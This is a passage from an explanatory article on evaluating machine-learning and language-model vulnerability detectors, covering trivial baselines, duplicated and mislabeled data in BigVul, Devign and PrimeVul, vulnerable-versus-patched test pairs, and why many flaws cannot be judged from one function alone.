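|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul, F1 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign, F1 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Devign, accuracy | 67.6% | 63.2% | 52.1% |
| DiverseVul, F1 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The clearest warning comes from BigVul, where a classifier using only word counts scores 0.86. A constant answer scores almost nothing there, so the 0.86 must come from the words, and the best published score is only 0.10 higher. On Devign, where accuracy is the more informative score, the best detector beats a constant answer by 15.5 points, and word counts alone account for about 11 of them.

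On DiverseVul, a newer dataset that combines code from many projects, a word-count classifier barely beat flagging everything, while the best published detector did much better. Risse and colleagues rightly treat this as a sign of fewer exploitable cues, but not as proof. They are less consistent about the other two datasets, asserting in the introduction that published detectors rely on misleading features but conceding in the results section that they did not prove this.

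Researchers who compare each new detector only with earlier ones cannot tell whether all of them score about the same as a classifier based on word counts. In *Direction for Detection*, Ristea, McFadden and colleagues surveyed 87 influential works on automated vulnerability detection and found no significant upward trend in self-reported F1 on the three most popular datasets. They describe feedback loops in which datasets, problem statements, baselines and metrics keep one another in use. The lack of a trend is only weak evidence of stagnation, though, because the surveyed papers split and clean the data differently.

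### What does a tie prove?

A tie removes the score as evidence of the ability, but it doesn't show that the ability is absent. It doesn't even show that the two predictors agree on individual examples. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which tests language models that judge where an AI agent's work went wrong, uses a simple identity:

model's accuracy − trivial classifier's accuracy = gains − losses

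Gains are the share of examples that only the model gets right, and losses are the share that only the trivial classifier gets right. If both have 70% accuracy, they could make identical errors, in which case gains and losses are both zero. Gains and losses could also both be 20%, in which case the model is clearly doing something different from the classifier. Researchers who report only the two accuracies leave out the gains and losses needed to distinguish these cases.

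Even when a trivial classifier scores well, the model being studied may not rely on the same shortcut. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took 600 examples that a trivial classifier had answered correctly, half from SNLI and half from a related language inference task. They kept the sentence that could give the answer away and rewrote another so that the right answer changed. In one SNLI example, the hypothesis was that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise put her in a green field, and the rewritten one put her in the Sahara. A model that used only the hypothesis would have given the same answer both times. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, gave the new right answer in 75% to 90% of cases for seven of the eight kinds of change, but in only 42% of cases when the answer changed from "open" to "true".

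RoBERTa had used the rewritten sentences even though it could have learned an easier method from its training data. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong trivial classifier is a warning that a model might be ignoring part of the input, but doesn't prove that it is. However, RoBERTa scored 91% on SNLI with both sentences and 70% with only the hypothesis, so the hypothesis alone could not explain 21 points of its accuracy. UniXcoder has no such margin over the metrics in F1.

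### Four tests for equal computation

Weissberg and colleagues knew that equal scores could come from different computations. They proposed that the language models rely on information equivalent to the metrics, and named four conditions that must hold if this is true.

Linear regressions predicted the logarithm of most metrics well from the activations that each model passes to its final classification layer. For the number of nodes in the syntax tree, R² (the share of the variation that a regression accounts for) was 0.91 in UniXcoder, 0.86 in PDBERT and 0.80 in CodeGen 2.5. As with any probe, this doesn't show that the models use the information.

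They added the 23 metrics to the same activations and retrained the classification layers, which changed F1 by less than 0.14 points on average. If the metrics and activations had contained complementary information, the combination should have scored higher. But the metrics would also add nothing if the model detected flaws and its activations already encoded the metrics. The lack of a gain therefore supports the proposal only mildly, although a gain would have refuted it.

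**Correlation.** The models' predictions correlated with the metrics, most strongly for the metrics that were easiest to read from the activations. This is the least informative of the four tests because vulnerable functions in PrimeVul tend to be more complex, so even a perfect detector's predictions would correlate with complexity.

**Intervention.** For each function, they retrieved the preceding and following commits from the project's history and applied those changes to the code. They recorded how far each change moved the metrics and how far it moved the model's prediction, and then fitted a linear regression from one to the other. With Δy for the actual change in the prediction and Δs for the change that the regression expects from the metrics,

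R² = 1 − Σ(Δy − Δs)² / Σ(Δy − mean Δy)²

R² is 1 if the metrics account for every shift in the prediction and 0 if they account for none.

| Model | R² |
|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 0.42 |
| PDBERT | 0.38 |
| LineVul | 0.25 |
| CodeGen 2.5 | near 0 |
| StarCoder 2 | near 0 |

Weissberg and colleagues interpret the first three values as a causal dependence on the metrics. That may be right, but their intervention changes more than the metrics. A real commit that adds three local variables also adds logic, names and function calls, and sometimes it introduces or repairs a flaw. Any of these could change the prediction, and the change would be wrongly attributed to the metrics. The researchers chose real commits because artificial edits might produce code unlike anything the models had seen, and they acknowledge that hidden variables could bias the estimate in either direction. Even if the estimate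 is accurate, an R² of 0.42 leaves more than half of the variation in UniXcoder's predictions unexplained. These numbers don't fully support their broader conclusion that the models extract nothing fundamentally different from counts of lines or loops.

The near-zero values for the largest models, CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2, could mean that they analyze code in a more sophisticated way or that they rely on simple features the 23 metrics leave out. Weissberg and colleagues favor the second explanation, because a more sophisticated analysis should have produced clearly better detection, and both models have a lower F1 than the metrics. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive. StarCoder 2 has the best balanced accuracy of all, so "better" depends on the measure. Errors in the labels, which Risse and colleagues also examined, could hide a real ability, and a sophisticated analysis can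 still fail. Nobody yet knows what behavior a circuit study of these two models' verdicts would explain.

### Choosing trivial classifiers for a new task

Most cues originate in how the dataset was built, so that is a good place to start. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines benchmarks in which a model has to find the step where an AI agent's run went wrong. In one of them, researchers could confirm a decisive step by replaying the run in only 11.1% of failures. In the others, the label followed a convention and often marked the point where the agent gave up. Where such labels dominate, a rule that always picks the last step is almost always right. On the confirmed failures alone, rules based on position did little better than chance. In vulnerability data, the likely cues are features that distinguish functions changed by security commits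 from other functions, such as size, project, and the words in names and comments.

It helps to run several trivial classifiers, each limited to a different kind of feature. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) does this for programs that tell AI-written text from human writing. The study classifies text using 27 surface features, such as sentence length and the rate of punctuation marks, and separately using word frequencies. On two collections of scientific abstracts, formatting alone performed near chance, but word frequencies separated the classes almost perfectly. Someone who checked only the formatting would have wrongly concluded that a trivial classifier couldn't separate the classes in these collections.

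Whether a feature is trivial depends on the claim. A difference in line breaks that comes from how someone collected the texts is not evidence of who wrote them, but a difference in style may be exactly what a detector should use. A tool that only ranks functions for review can legitimately use the number of pointer operations, but that number cannot support a claim that a model recognizes a particular missing check.

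For the comparison to be fair, the trivial classifier should also have the same training labels as the model, be evaluated on the same test set with the same metric, and be tuned enough to perform its best. GPT-4o's F1 of 5.31 was lower than the metrics classifier's, but the metrics classifier had been trained on PrimeVul's labels and GPT-4o had not. The gap therefore shows only that GPT-4o lacked information about what vulnerable functions in PrimeVul typically look like. A fairer baseline for a prompted model is a fixed rule that uses no labels from the dataset, such as flagging the longest functions.

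Results on one split of the data may not carry over to another. In *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features*, Chiu (2026) used five easily computed metrics on Devign. When the training and test sets each included functions from both of Devign's projects, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.638, against 0.456 for random ranking. When training used one project and testing used the other, the area was 0.434, against 0.426 for random ranking. These figures call for some caution because replacing the names in the code changed the scores, even though the five metrics don't depend on names.

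Some benchmarks come without training data. For these, *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes cross-validation, which means training a restricted model on most of the test set, testing it on the rest, and repeating until every example has been tested. The paper applies this to questions about images, using a language model that never sees the images. Training raised the model's score by 17.9 and 13.1 points on two benchmarks, so testing it without training would have missed much of what can be predicted from the text alone.

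When researchers suspect a particular cue, they can also remove its effect. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (2026) examines vulnerability probes on eight code models, using data in which vulnerable code is 20% longer on average. The researchers removed the part of the activations that length could predict. The best probes still ranked a vulnerable function above a benign one about 65% of the time, almost the same as before, so length does not explain most of that modest signal.

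When a trivial classifier fails, it rules out only the cues in its input. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrate this by hiding the answer in a pair of code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. A classifier given only one of the sentences performs at chance, but a model given both can get a perfect score from the code words alone. They found a milder case in SNLI itself. A classifier given only the hypothesis got 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. The added noun is useless to a human reader, but it let the classifier solve 15% of the examples that had seemed too hard for shortcuts.

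## Does the behavior survive new data and altered inputs?

Researchers can also look for shortcuts by changing the test data so that a suspected cue no longer helps, then checking whether the model's score drops.

The C function below has a common flaw. It reserves 32 bytes for a name and copies the input there without checking its length, so a longer input overwrites neighboring memory.

```c
void save_name(const char *input) {
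    char name[32];
    strcpy(name, input);
    store(name);
}
```

Suppose a model's training data includes this function with the label "vulnerable". Each test below rules out a different explanation of a good score.

| Test | What the test set contains | What a good score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Other functions from the same dataset, perhaps including copies of `save_name` | Learning that fits only the training examples, provided there are no copies |
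| Duplicates removed | No copies of `save_name`, even with new spacing or a new function name | Recall of copied functions |
| Later dates | Functions that programmers fixed after all the training examples | Knowledge of later fixes, or of similar fixes in the same commit |
| Unseen projects | An unchecked `strcpy` in a program absent from the training data | Recognition of a project's names and habits |
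| Meaning-preserving edits | A test function with, for example, `input` renamed to `x7` | Dependence on whatever the edit changed |
| Fixed version | A test function with a length check added before the copy | Dependence only on what the two versions share |

### Copies of training examples

Researchers usually split a dataset at random, with perhaps 80% of the functions for training and 10% for the final test. But programmers copy code, and many datasets contain several versions of the same project, so the test set can contain copies of training functions. A model that has memorized `save_name` will classify a copy correctly without analyzing it.

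Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, measured how much near-copies affect the scores of LineVul, a detector built on CodeBERT. They trained it on four datasets and tested it with and without the test functions that had near-copies in the training data. A near-copy had the same label but could differ in names or a few statements. They scored LineVul using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing.

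| Dataset | Functions with a near-copy | Score with copies | Score without copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 17% | 0.830 | 0.829 |
| Devign | 10% | 0.284 | 0.244 |
| D2A | 98% | 0.774 | 0.141 |
| Juliet | 84% | 0.909 | 0.814 |

The largest fall, 82%, was on D2A, where LineVul's recall dropped from 63% to 5%. D2A takes its labels from a tool that scans code for possible errors, and it repeats a function each time the tool flags another line in it. Two of its six projects also share much of their code. On D2A, LineVul had mostly been recognizing functions from its training data. D2A is an extreme case, since the other falls were at most 14%.

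BigVul's score hardly changed, although word counts alone reach an F1 of 0.86 on that dataset. Removing copies therefore does not remove other shortcuts.

Researchers can also miss copies of training examples in their test data. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* reports that 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul, and 18.9% of those in CVEFixes, were identical to training functions except for formatting. In DiverseVul, the share was still 3.3% after duplicates were removed, because the removal method treated functions with different spacing as different. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) examined 90 datasets in which information about test examples could leak into training. For 49 of them, the datasets' creators never addressed the problem.

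### Later commits and unfamiliar projects

A programmer who finds the flaw in `save_name` may fix the same mistake in `save_title` in the same commit. A random split can put one of these functions in the training set and the other in the test set. It can also put a repaired function in the training set and its older, vulnerable version in the test set. A detector in real use doesn't have this advantage, because it can't be trained on fixes that nobody has written yet.

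Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to remove these links. They merged the security commits from BigVul, CrossVul, CVEFixes and DiverseVul, and left out Devign because many of its commits were unrelated to security. They stripped spaces and line breaks from every function, discarded functions that a commit had only reformatted, and removed duplicates. After labeling the functions, they split them by commit date, using the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for validation and the newest 10% for testing. They kept functions from the same commit in the same set.

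They then tested StarCoder2. The last column shows the share of vulnerable functions the model found while flagging at most 0.5% of benign functions.

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Vulnerable functions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68.26% | 30.9% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3.09% | 3.2% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.05% | 10.4% |

The fall in F1 from 68.26% to 3.09% somewhat exaggerates the drop in performance, because F1 depends on the base rate and the BigVul-trained model classified nearly everything in PrimeVul as safe. But the measure in the last column is affected by neither, and it also fell by nine-tenths. Training on PrimeVul recovered some of the lost performance, so part of the drop came from moving a model between datasets. The rest could come from copies, dates or labels, since PrimeVul changed all three at once.

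Ding and colleagues also checked whether the shortage of vulnerable training examples was the cause. They trained UniXcoder with up to 40 times as much weight on the vulnerable class, but it still missed about 90% of vulnerable functions under the 0.5% limit. These results show that BigVul scores were a poor guide to performance elsewhere, but the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

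Splitting by date helps less with today's general-purpose models. Nong and colleagues point out that when developers don't disclose their training data, researchers can no longer assume that a model hasn't seen the test set. PrimeVul's code was public by 2024, so newer models may have been trained on both the flaws and their fixes, and memorization could have contributed to Opus 5.5's score on PrimeVul's pairs. Testing only on flaws that programmers fixed after the model's training ended would avoid this problem.

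PrimeVul's split also allows functions from one project to appear in both the training and test sets. A model may learn that one project's memory functions are often vulnerable, which doesn't help it with a different program. The code metrics that Chiu tested on Devign did little better than random ranking on a project that wasn't in the training data. Ding and colleagues cite a much larger evaluation, covering hundreds of projects, in which deep-learning detectors also failed to generalize to projects they hadn't been trained on.

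Test results also depend on which benign functions are included. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning Based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that models with published recall or F1 scores of up to 99% did worse on entire codebases than on code from vulnerability-fixing commits alone.

### Edits that keep the flaw

Researchers can also alter the test functions. The version of `save_name` below has a renamed parameter and an irrelevant comment but the same flaw, so a detector's output should not change.

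```c
void save_name(const char *x7) {
    char name[32];
    /* load the next frame */
    strcpy(name, x7);
    store(name);
}
```

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, applied ten such edits, and a random mix of them, to the test functions of six older code models. Average accuracy fell by only 2.5 points on Devign, and average F1 fell by 4.3 points on a second dataset, VulDeePecker.

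On Devign, renaming, adding spaces and deleting comments lowered accuracy by about one point or less, but reordering a function's parameters lowered it by up to 10.6 points, depending on the model. Pasting code from the training set into a comment reduced it by up to 11.5 points, and defining and calling an extra function reduced it by up to 18.1.

When Risse and Böhme made the same edit to the training data, the models recovered about two-thirds of the lost score. But after training on a different edit, the models lost 3.2 points on Devign and 5.9 on VulDeePecker, more than they lost without any edited training data. They had learned to ignore one particular edit rather than irrelevant changes in general. Training on a mixture of edits helped somewhat with an edit left out of the mixture.

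The small average losses show that most verdicts did not depend on the details that the edits changed. But stability is weak evidence of detection. A program that flags every function is perfectly stable, and one that flags functions with many lines would give the same verdict after a parameter was renamed. Researchers also need to test an edit that should change the verdict.

### Edits that remove the flaw

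Adding one line to `save_name` makes it safe:

```c
void save_name(const char *input) {
    char name[32];
    if (strlen(input) >= sizeof(name)) return;
    strcpy(name, input);
    store(name);
}
```

Risse and Böhme paired Devign's vulnerable functions with their fixed versions to make VulnPatchPairs, a dataset of about 13,100 pairs. Their six models had scored between 63% and 69% accuracy on Devign's usual test, but they scored between 29% and 53% on the pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Training on pairs raised accuracy on pairs to between 57% and 62%, but those models scored only 55% to 58% on the usual test.

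Three models scored well below 50% on the pairs. A model that couldn't distinguish the two versions would score exactly 50%, so something about the fixes must have led these models to flag the fixed versions more often than the vulnerable ones.

### Why a fix can make code look riskier

Bian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating fix reversal*, traced a similar pattern on PrimeVul mainly to function length. They compared the probabilities of a flaw that each model assigned to the two versions in a pair, rather than its yes-or-no predictions. CodeBERT, UniXcoder, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 assigned a higher probability to the vulnerable version in only 42% to 46% of 564 test pairs.

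In PrimeVul's training set, 0.27% of the shortest fifth of functions are vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest fifth. But fixes usually add code, and the fixed version is longer in 475 of the 564 test pairs. A model that has learned to treat length as a sign of risk will therefore tend to rate the fixed version as riskier than the vulnerable one.

A rule that looks only at length ranks a random vulnerable function above a random benign one 81% of the time, and CodeBERT does so 84% of the time, so the ordinary score barely distinguishes them. On pairs of vulnerable and benign versions of the same function, the length rule ranks the vulnerable version higher only 14% of the time.

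To test whether length was the cause, Bian and colleagues inserted comments from unrelated functions into the vulnerable versions of 133 pairs. Before this change, the four models ranked the vulnerable version higher in 12% to 28% of the pairs. After the comments made it the longer version, they ranked it higher in 59% to 91%. Adding the same comments to both versions raised the range only to 20% to 33%, so most of the change came from the difference in length.

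When the added comments made the two versions equally long, CodeBERT ranked the vulnerable one higher in 83% of pairs and CodeT5 in 77%, while the other two models were near 50%. When the comments consisted only of hyphens, CodeBERT's figure was 28%. There is strong evidence that length misled the models, but the evidence that it was also hiding some real sensitivity to the fixes depends on what text the comments contain.

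The reversal also depends on the training data. On BigVul, where the researchers had added most of the fixed versions to the training set as benign examples, CodeBERT ranked the vulnerable version higher in 60% of pairs. When they removed those fixed versions and retrained the model, the figure fell to 48%.

Bian and colleagues also propose a remedy, CFVul, which trains a model to rate the vulnerable version as riskier when it treats both versions as equally long. This raised CodeBERT's score on PrimeVul's pairs from 42% to 59%. But fixes add code, so a rule that always rates the shorter function as riskier would get about 86%. Rankings of pairs therefore need a trivial baseline too. CFVul's rankings no longer followed the change in length, so its gain does not seem to come from rating shorter functions as riskier.

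### Training on unrelated or patched code

A detector might fail on pairs because its training never required it to tell a vulnerable function from a similar safe one. Huang, Sun and colleagues tested this in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) with TrapEval, an evaluation built on two datasets. Both contain the same roughly 24,700 vulnerable functions. One adds 19,418 unrelated benign functions, and the other adds 19,418 patched versions of the vulnerable ones.

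The researchers fine-tuned five models, each with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, on each dataset. They trained each model once to give only a verdict and once to write out its reasoning first. For the second method, a more advanced model wrote the example explanations after seeing the right answers.

The table shows the models trained with unrelated benign code. The F1 scores come from the test with unrelated code, and the other columns show the shares of vulnerable and patched functions that each model flagged in the test with patched code.

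| Model | F1, verdict only | Flagged, verdict only: vulnerable / patched | Flagged, with reasoning: vulnerable / patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.7% | 97.5% / 94.4% | 63.4% / 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 83.9% | 97.8% / 94.4% | 64.2% / 60.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.7% | 97.0% / 94.4% | 69.4% / 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 78.2% | 96.9% / 95.2% | 46.3% / 40.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 82.1% | 97.4% / 94.8% | 58.5% / 53.5% |

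Without written reasoning, all five models distinguished vulnerable functions from unrelated code fairly well, but they flagged nearly every patched function as vulnerable. Their F1 score on the patched-code test was still about 72%, roughly what a program that flagged every function would get.

Memorization may explain part of this. Qwen3-8B flagged 84% of the vulnerable functions in the test with unrelated code and 97% in the test with patched code, and the other four models showed similar increases. Both datasets use the same vulnerable functions, so each model should have flagged about the same share in either test. If the researchers split the two datasets into training and test sets separately, many vulnerable functions in the second test would have been in the models' training data. The models could then have flagged the patched versions because they closely resembled memorized functions.

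Training on patched code helped only a little. Without written reasoning, these models had an F1 of 59% to 68% in the patched-code test, and they flagged vulnerable functions 5 to 11 points more often than patched ones. With unrelated code, the difference ranged from −3 to +2 points. A model that had learned to recognize flaws should have passed both tests.

Written reasoning greatly reduced false alarms on patched code, but the models also missed many more vulnerable functions. In the table, the gap between the shares of vulnerable and patched functions flagged was 1.7 to 3.4 points without reasoning and 3.3 to 5.9 points with it. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from flagging fewer functions of both kinds. Many of the written explanations also misstated the order in which code runs or what library functions do.

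Reasoning made the models more stable. Under seven meaning-preserving edits, F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points for the models that gave only a verdict, but mostly by about one point or less for the models that reasoned first.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether the models did better on larger fixes. Qwen3-8B's F1 without reasoning rose from 50% on the most similar pairs to 63% on the least similar. All five verdict-only models showed this trend, but the correlations were tiny, below 0.08 in absolute value. The models that reasoned first showed no detectable trend.

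The researchers warn that this could be a floor effect, with scores already too low to fall much further on harder pairs. The missing trend is therefore not good evidence that reasoning stopped the models from relying on surface cues. The trend in the other models is ambiguous too, since small fixes are harder to spot even for human experts.

### Are pairs unrealistically hard?

Developers often want to know which of thousands of functions to inspect first, but they rarely have to choose between a function and its repaired version. A model that flags both versions of `save_name` may still direct them to the right part of a program, so its average score on pairs can understate how useful it is.

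Some pairs are also unfair tests. If every caller of `save_name` already limits the input to 31 characters, the missing check does no harm, but a model given only the function has no information about its callers. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* reports that its researchers would often want to see how the program calls a function before judging it. A short input limit can also make a pair unfair. CodeBERT reads only the first 510 tokens, and Bian and colleagues found that in 79% of PrimeVul's vulnerable training functions with more than 4,000 tokens, the whole fix comes after that point. The model then receives identical text for both versions, so its failure is not evidence about whether it could have recognized the flaw.

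These are good reasons to give models more context and to leave out pairs whose difference they cannot see, but not to drop the test. A tool that keeps flagging `save_name` after someone has fixed it will waste developers' time and can't be used to confirm a repair. Opus 5.5 also did far better than chance on the pairs when it had access to the surrounding code, so the task is not impossible.

Supplying more knowledge about flaws is not enough by itself. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* studies systems that look up descriptions of known vulnerabilities before judging a function. Even when the researchers supplied the relevant knowledge directly, the pair-correct score was only 51%, though that is about twice the most that random flagging can achieve.

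When a model fails on fair pairs, its verdicts are not evidence that it recognizes the flaw. They may still reflect another tendency, such as flagging code that copies outside input into a small buffer, which a circuit study could explain if it described the tendency accurately. Cichoń and Dmitruk's probe showed that the failure doesn't prove the model lacks information about the flaw, either.

Success on pairs can also mislead, because a model might classify any function with an added check as safe. Changing the new line in `save_name` to `if (strlen(input) >= 64) return;` would test this. The function would still look repaired, but a 40-character input would overflow the 32-byte buffer. Bian and colleagues did not test such false fixes but plan to in future work.

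## Are the labels right, and can the question be answered from the input?

All the scores so far count a verdict as right when it matches the dataset's label. If the label is wrong, a correct verdict is counted as wrong. If the code a detector receives doesn't contain enough information to decide, no detector can answer reliably. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme checked for both problems by hand.

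### An audit of 300 functions

They randomly drew 100 functions labeled vulnerable from each of BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. Two of them, both security researchers, independently reviewed all 300, which took more than 150 hours. For each function, they read the commit that had supposedly fixed it and any CVE record (an entry in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities). They first decided whether the function was the source of a real flaw. If so, they decided whether anyone could identify the flaw from the function alone.

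The reviewers agreed on the first question for 82% of functions and on the second for 98%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64 for the first question and 0.96 for the second. The reviewers settled their disagreements by discussion. The table gives the number of functions out of 100, and the last three columns give the reasons for wrong labels.

| Dataset | Truly vulnerable | Commit fixed no flaw | Structural change | Unrelated change |
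|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 39 | 13 | 29 | 19 |
| Devign | 47 | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| DiverseVul | 65 | 1 | 23 | 11 |

The first kind of error was most common in Devign, a dataset built by searching commit messages for security-related words. Structural changes are edits required by a repair elsewhere. If a programmer fixes a buffer overflow by adding a size parameter to a function, every caller must pass the new parameter, and the dataset labels all the callers vulnerable. Unrelated changes include new comments and spacing.

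*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives an example from the compression library zstd. One security commit changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four vulnerable. In three of them, the commit only added debugging messages. The fourth could write one byte past the end of a buffer, and the commit added the missing check.

### Why audits disagree

Croft and colleagues had earlier checked 70 functions labeled vulnerable in each of their datasets. They judged 54% of the labels right in BigVul, 80% in Devign and 29% in D2A. Risse and colleagues give two reasons why their own figure for Devign is so much lower, but one of them is wrong. They say that the earlier audit covered both classes and that "safe" labels are more often right, but Croft and colleagues audited only the vulnerable class.

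The difference in standards is a more convincing reason. Croft and colleagues asked whether the changed code was relevant to the reported flaw, and they counted ambiguous cases as correct, including some functions that merely call vulnerable code. Risse and colleagues counted only the function at fault. On BigVul, the difference in results can't come from sampling, because all 70 functions in the earlier audit were also among the later 100. According to Zhang and Chen, the two audits agreed on 77% of the shared functions. Even experts who read the same function and commit often disagree about whether to call the function vulnerable.

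Zhang and Chen tried to settle such cases by running the code. They had an AI agent, Claude Opus 5, rebuild the old version of each program, construct inputs to trigger the suspected flaw, and repeat the attack on the fixed version. The agent confirmed a label only if a run showed that the function caused a fault. To reject a label, it had to attack the disputed code without causing a fault and explain from the source code why the label was wrong. This took about 20 minutes per function and cost about $60,000 for all 35,849 functions labeled vulnerable in three datasets.

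| Dataset | Confirmed | Rejected | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 40.5% | 43.4% | 16.1% |
| DiverseVul | 55.7% | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| PrimeVul | 92.2% | 1.4% | 6.3% |

Two reviewers checked a sample from each group without knowing the agent's decisions, and they supported at least 90% of those decisions in every group. On BigVul, the agent agreed with Risse and colleagues 77% of the time, about as often as the two human audits agreed with each other. The agent's standard is looser in one way, because the fault it confirms need not be the one in the CVE record or one an attacker can reach. Still, PrimeVul's stricter rules seem to have removed most of the wrong labels from its vulnerable class.

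### What would a perfect detector score?

None of these audits calculates how a perfect detector would score against the faulty labels, but their figures are sufficient to do so. Suppose that a share q of the functions labeled vulnerable really are, and that every "safe" label is right. A perfect detector flags only the truly vulnerable functions, so its precision is 1. It clears the wrongly labeled ones, which count as misses, so its recall is q. Its F1 is then

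F1 = 2q / (1 + q)

For BigVul, q is 0.39 and the F1 is 0.56. The ranges below use 95% intervals for q to reflect the uncertainty from sampling 100 functions.

| Dataset | Labels right | F1 of a perfect detector | Range | Best published F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 39% | 0.56 | 0.46–0.66 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 47% | 0.64 | 0.55–0.72 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 65% | 0.79 | 0.71–0.85 | 0.48 |

The best published detector on BigVul therefore scores far higher than a perfect one would. This is true even under more generous audits. If 54% of the labels are right, as Croft and colleagues found, a perfect detector would score 0.70. If every label that Zhang and Chen left unresolved were right, it would score 0.72. A perfect detector could score 0.96 only if at least 92% of the labels were right.

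These figures assume that every "safe" label is correct, so they are, if anything, too high. A perfect detector would also flag undiscovered flaws in functions labeled safe, and these would count as false alarms. If 1% of BigVul's "safe" functions were vulnerable, the detector's F1 on BigVul would fall from 0.56 to 0.49. The calculation also assumes that the test set has the same share of wrong labels as the sample.

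To reach an F1 of 0.96, a detector has to flag at least 92% of the functions labeled vulnerable. If only 39% of those functions are the source of a flaw, then for every 100 functions labeled vulnerable, the detector flagged at least 53 that are not. Zhang and Chen trained CodeT5 and LineVul on BigVul themselves and got 0.88 and 0.86, so the result does not depend on one published score. Even the word-count classifier scores above 0.56, which is about the highest F1 a detector could get without flagging any mislabeled functions. When they tested the same trained LineVul model against corrected labels, its precision fell from 0.91 to 0.47, while its recall hardly changed.

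These detectors have learned to predict BigVul's labels, including the wrong ones. Their behavior is closer to recognizing functions that security commits tend to change than to finding flaws.

### Flaws that depend on the rest of the program

Correct labels would not be enough. Of the 300 functions that Risse and colleagues reviewed, 151 were truly vulnerable, and they judged that none of these could be identified without information from outside the function. One example, from the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite, splits an array into equal parts. This simplified version keeps only the calculation at fault:

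```c
int part_size(int length, int num_splits) {
    if (length % num_splits != 0) return -1;
    return length / num_splits;
}
```

The first statement divides by `num_splits` to compute a remainder, so the program crashes if `num_splits` is zero. As with `save_name`, whether that can happen depends on the callers, so the same function could be vulnerable in one program but not in another.

In about half of the 151 cases, the answer depended on another function that the code called. In most of the rest it depended on the arguments, as it does here. A few depended on global variables, type definitions or the user's system.

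Risse and colleagues also took 90 functions labeled safe and tried to invent a reasonable program in which each would be vulnerable, succeeding for 82. This is weaker evidence because many C functions fail when a caller passes them a bad pointer, and the researchers themselves judged which programs were reasonable.

The finding that all 151 depend on context also reflects a strict standard. When a check in either the caller or the called function would have fixed the flaw, the reviewers blamed the called function, which makes the flaw depend on the arguments by definition. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a lower figure in *Graph Is the Verifier*. Given the code of 138 vulnerable functions and a summary of each flaw, Claude Opus 4.8 classified 99 (72%) as requiring outside evidence. The summaries may have made some flaws seem easier to identify than they would be for a detector. The share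 depends on the standard, but it was well above half in both studies.

Better labeling does not remove this problem. PrimeVul isolates commits that changed a single function, yet *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) describes a flaw that arises only because driver code may pass a null pointer while handling an error. Nong and colleagues therefore distinguish noisy data, which better labels can fix, from undecidable data, which they cannot. They cite an evaluation in which 31% of labels needed correction and a further one in six CVEs could not be decided from the code supplied.

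### What a circuit can compute

A circuit computes its output from the model's input and trained weights, so it cannot reliably compute an answer that the input does not determine. Suppose two programs contain the same function, but only one of the programs is vulnerable. A model that sees only the function gets the same input both times, so neither the model nor any circuit inside it can reliably classify both cases correctly.

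Conflicting labels for identical code are common. Zhang and Chen compared the three datasets after removing comments and differences in spacing. Of 25,807 distinct functions labeled vulnerable, 2,707 were also labeled safe. Many of these conflicts may be labeling errors rather than differences in context, but no detector that reads only the function can match both labels.

A model can still do better than chance, because the input may make one answer more likely. If 70% of the programs containing the TensorFlow function failed to check for zero, a model that always flagged the function would be right 70% of the time. The circuit behind that answer would estimate how likely the flaw is without detecting whether it is there.

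A model that has memorized the function's callers or its CVE record could also answer correctly, but memorization would not work on a program it had never seen.

Researchers can avoid the problem by changing the question. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) asks a model to report each potential flaw, its cause, and the conditions that trigger it, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. For the TensorFlow function, a correct report would be that the code crashes when `num_splits` is zero. The function alone determines that answer, so a circuit could compute it.

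Another option is to give the model more of the program. Li and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to look up callers, called functions and the flow of data before giving a verdict. It got 37.8% of PrimeVul's pairs right, compared with 27.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. An earlier agent with similar tools scored 32.7 points lower, so access to context was not enough by itself. When the researchers rewarded only correct verdicts in training, and not the evidence the model cited, its score fell to 27.7% and it flagged both versions more often.

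### What AI agents find in whole programs

The failures described so far concern isolated functions. AI agents can now read an entire program, compile it and run it on inputs they choose, and in 2026 they are finding many real flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the share of vulnerabilities models find on CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities in real software, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

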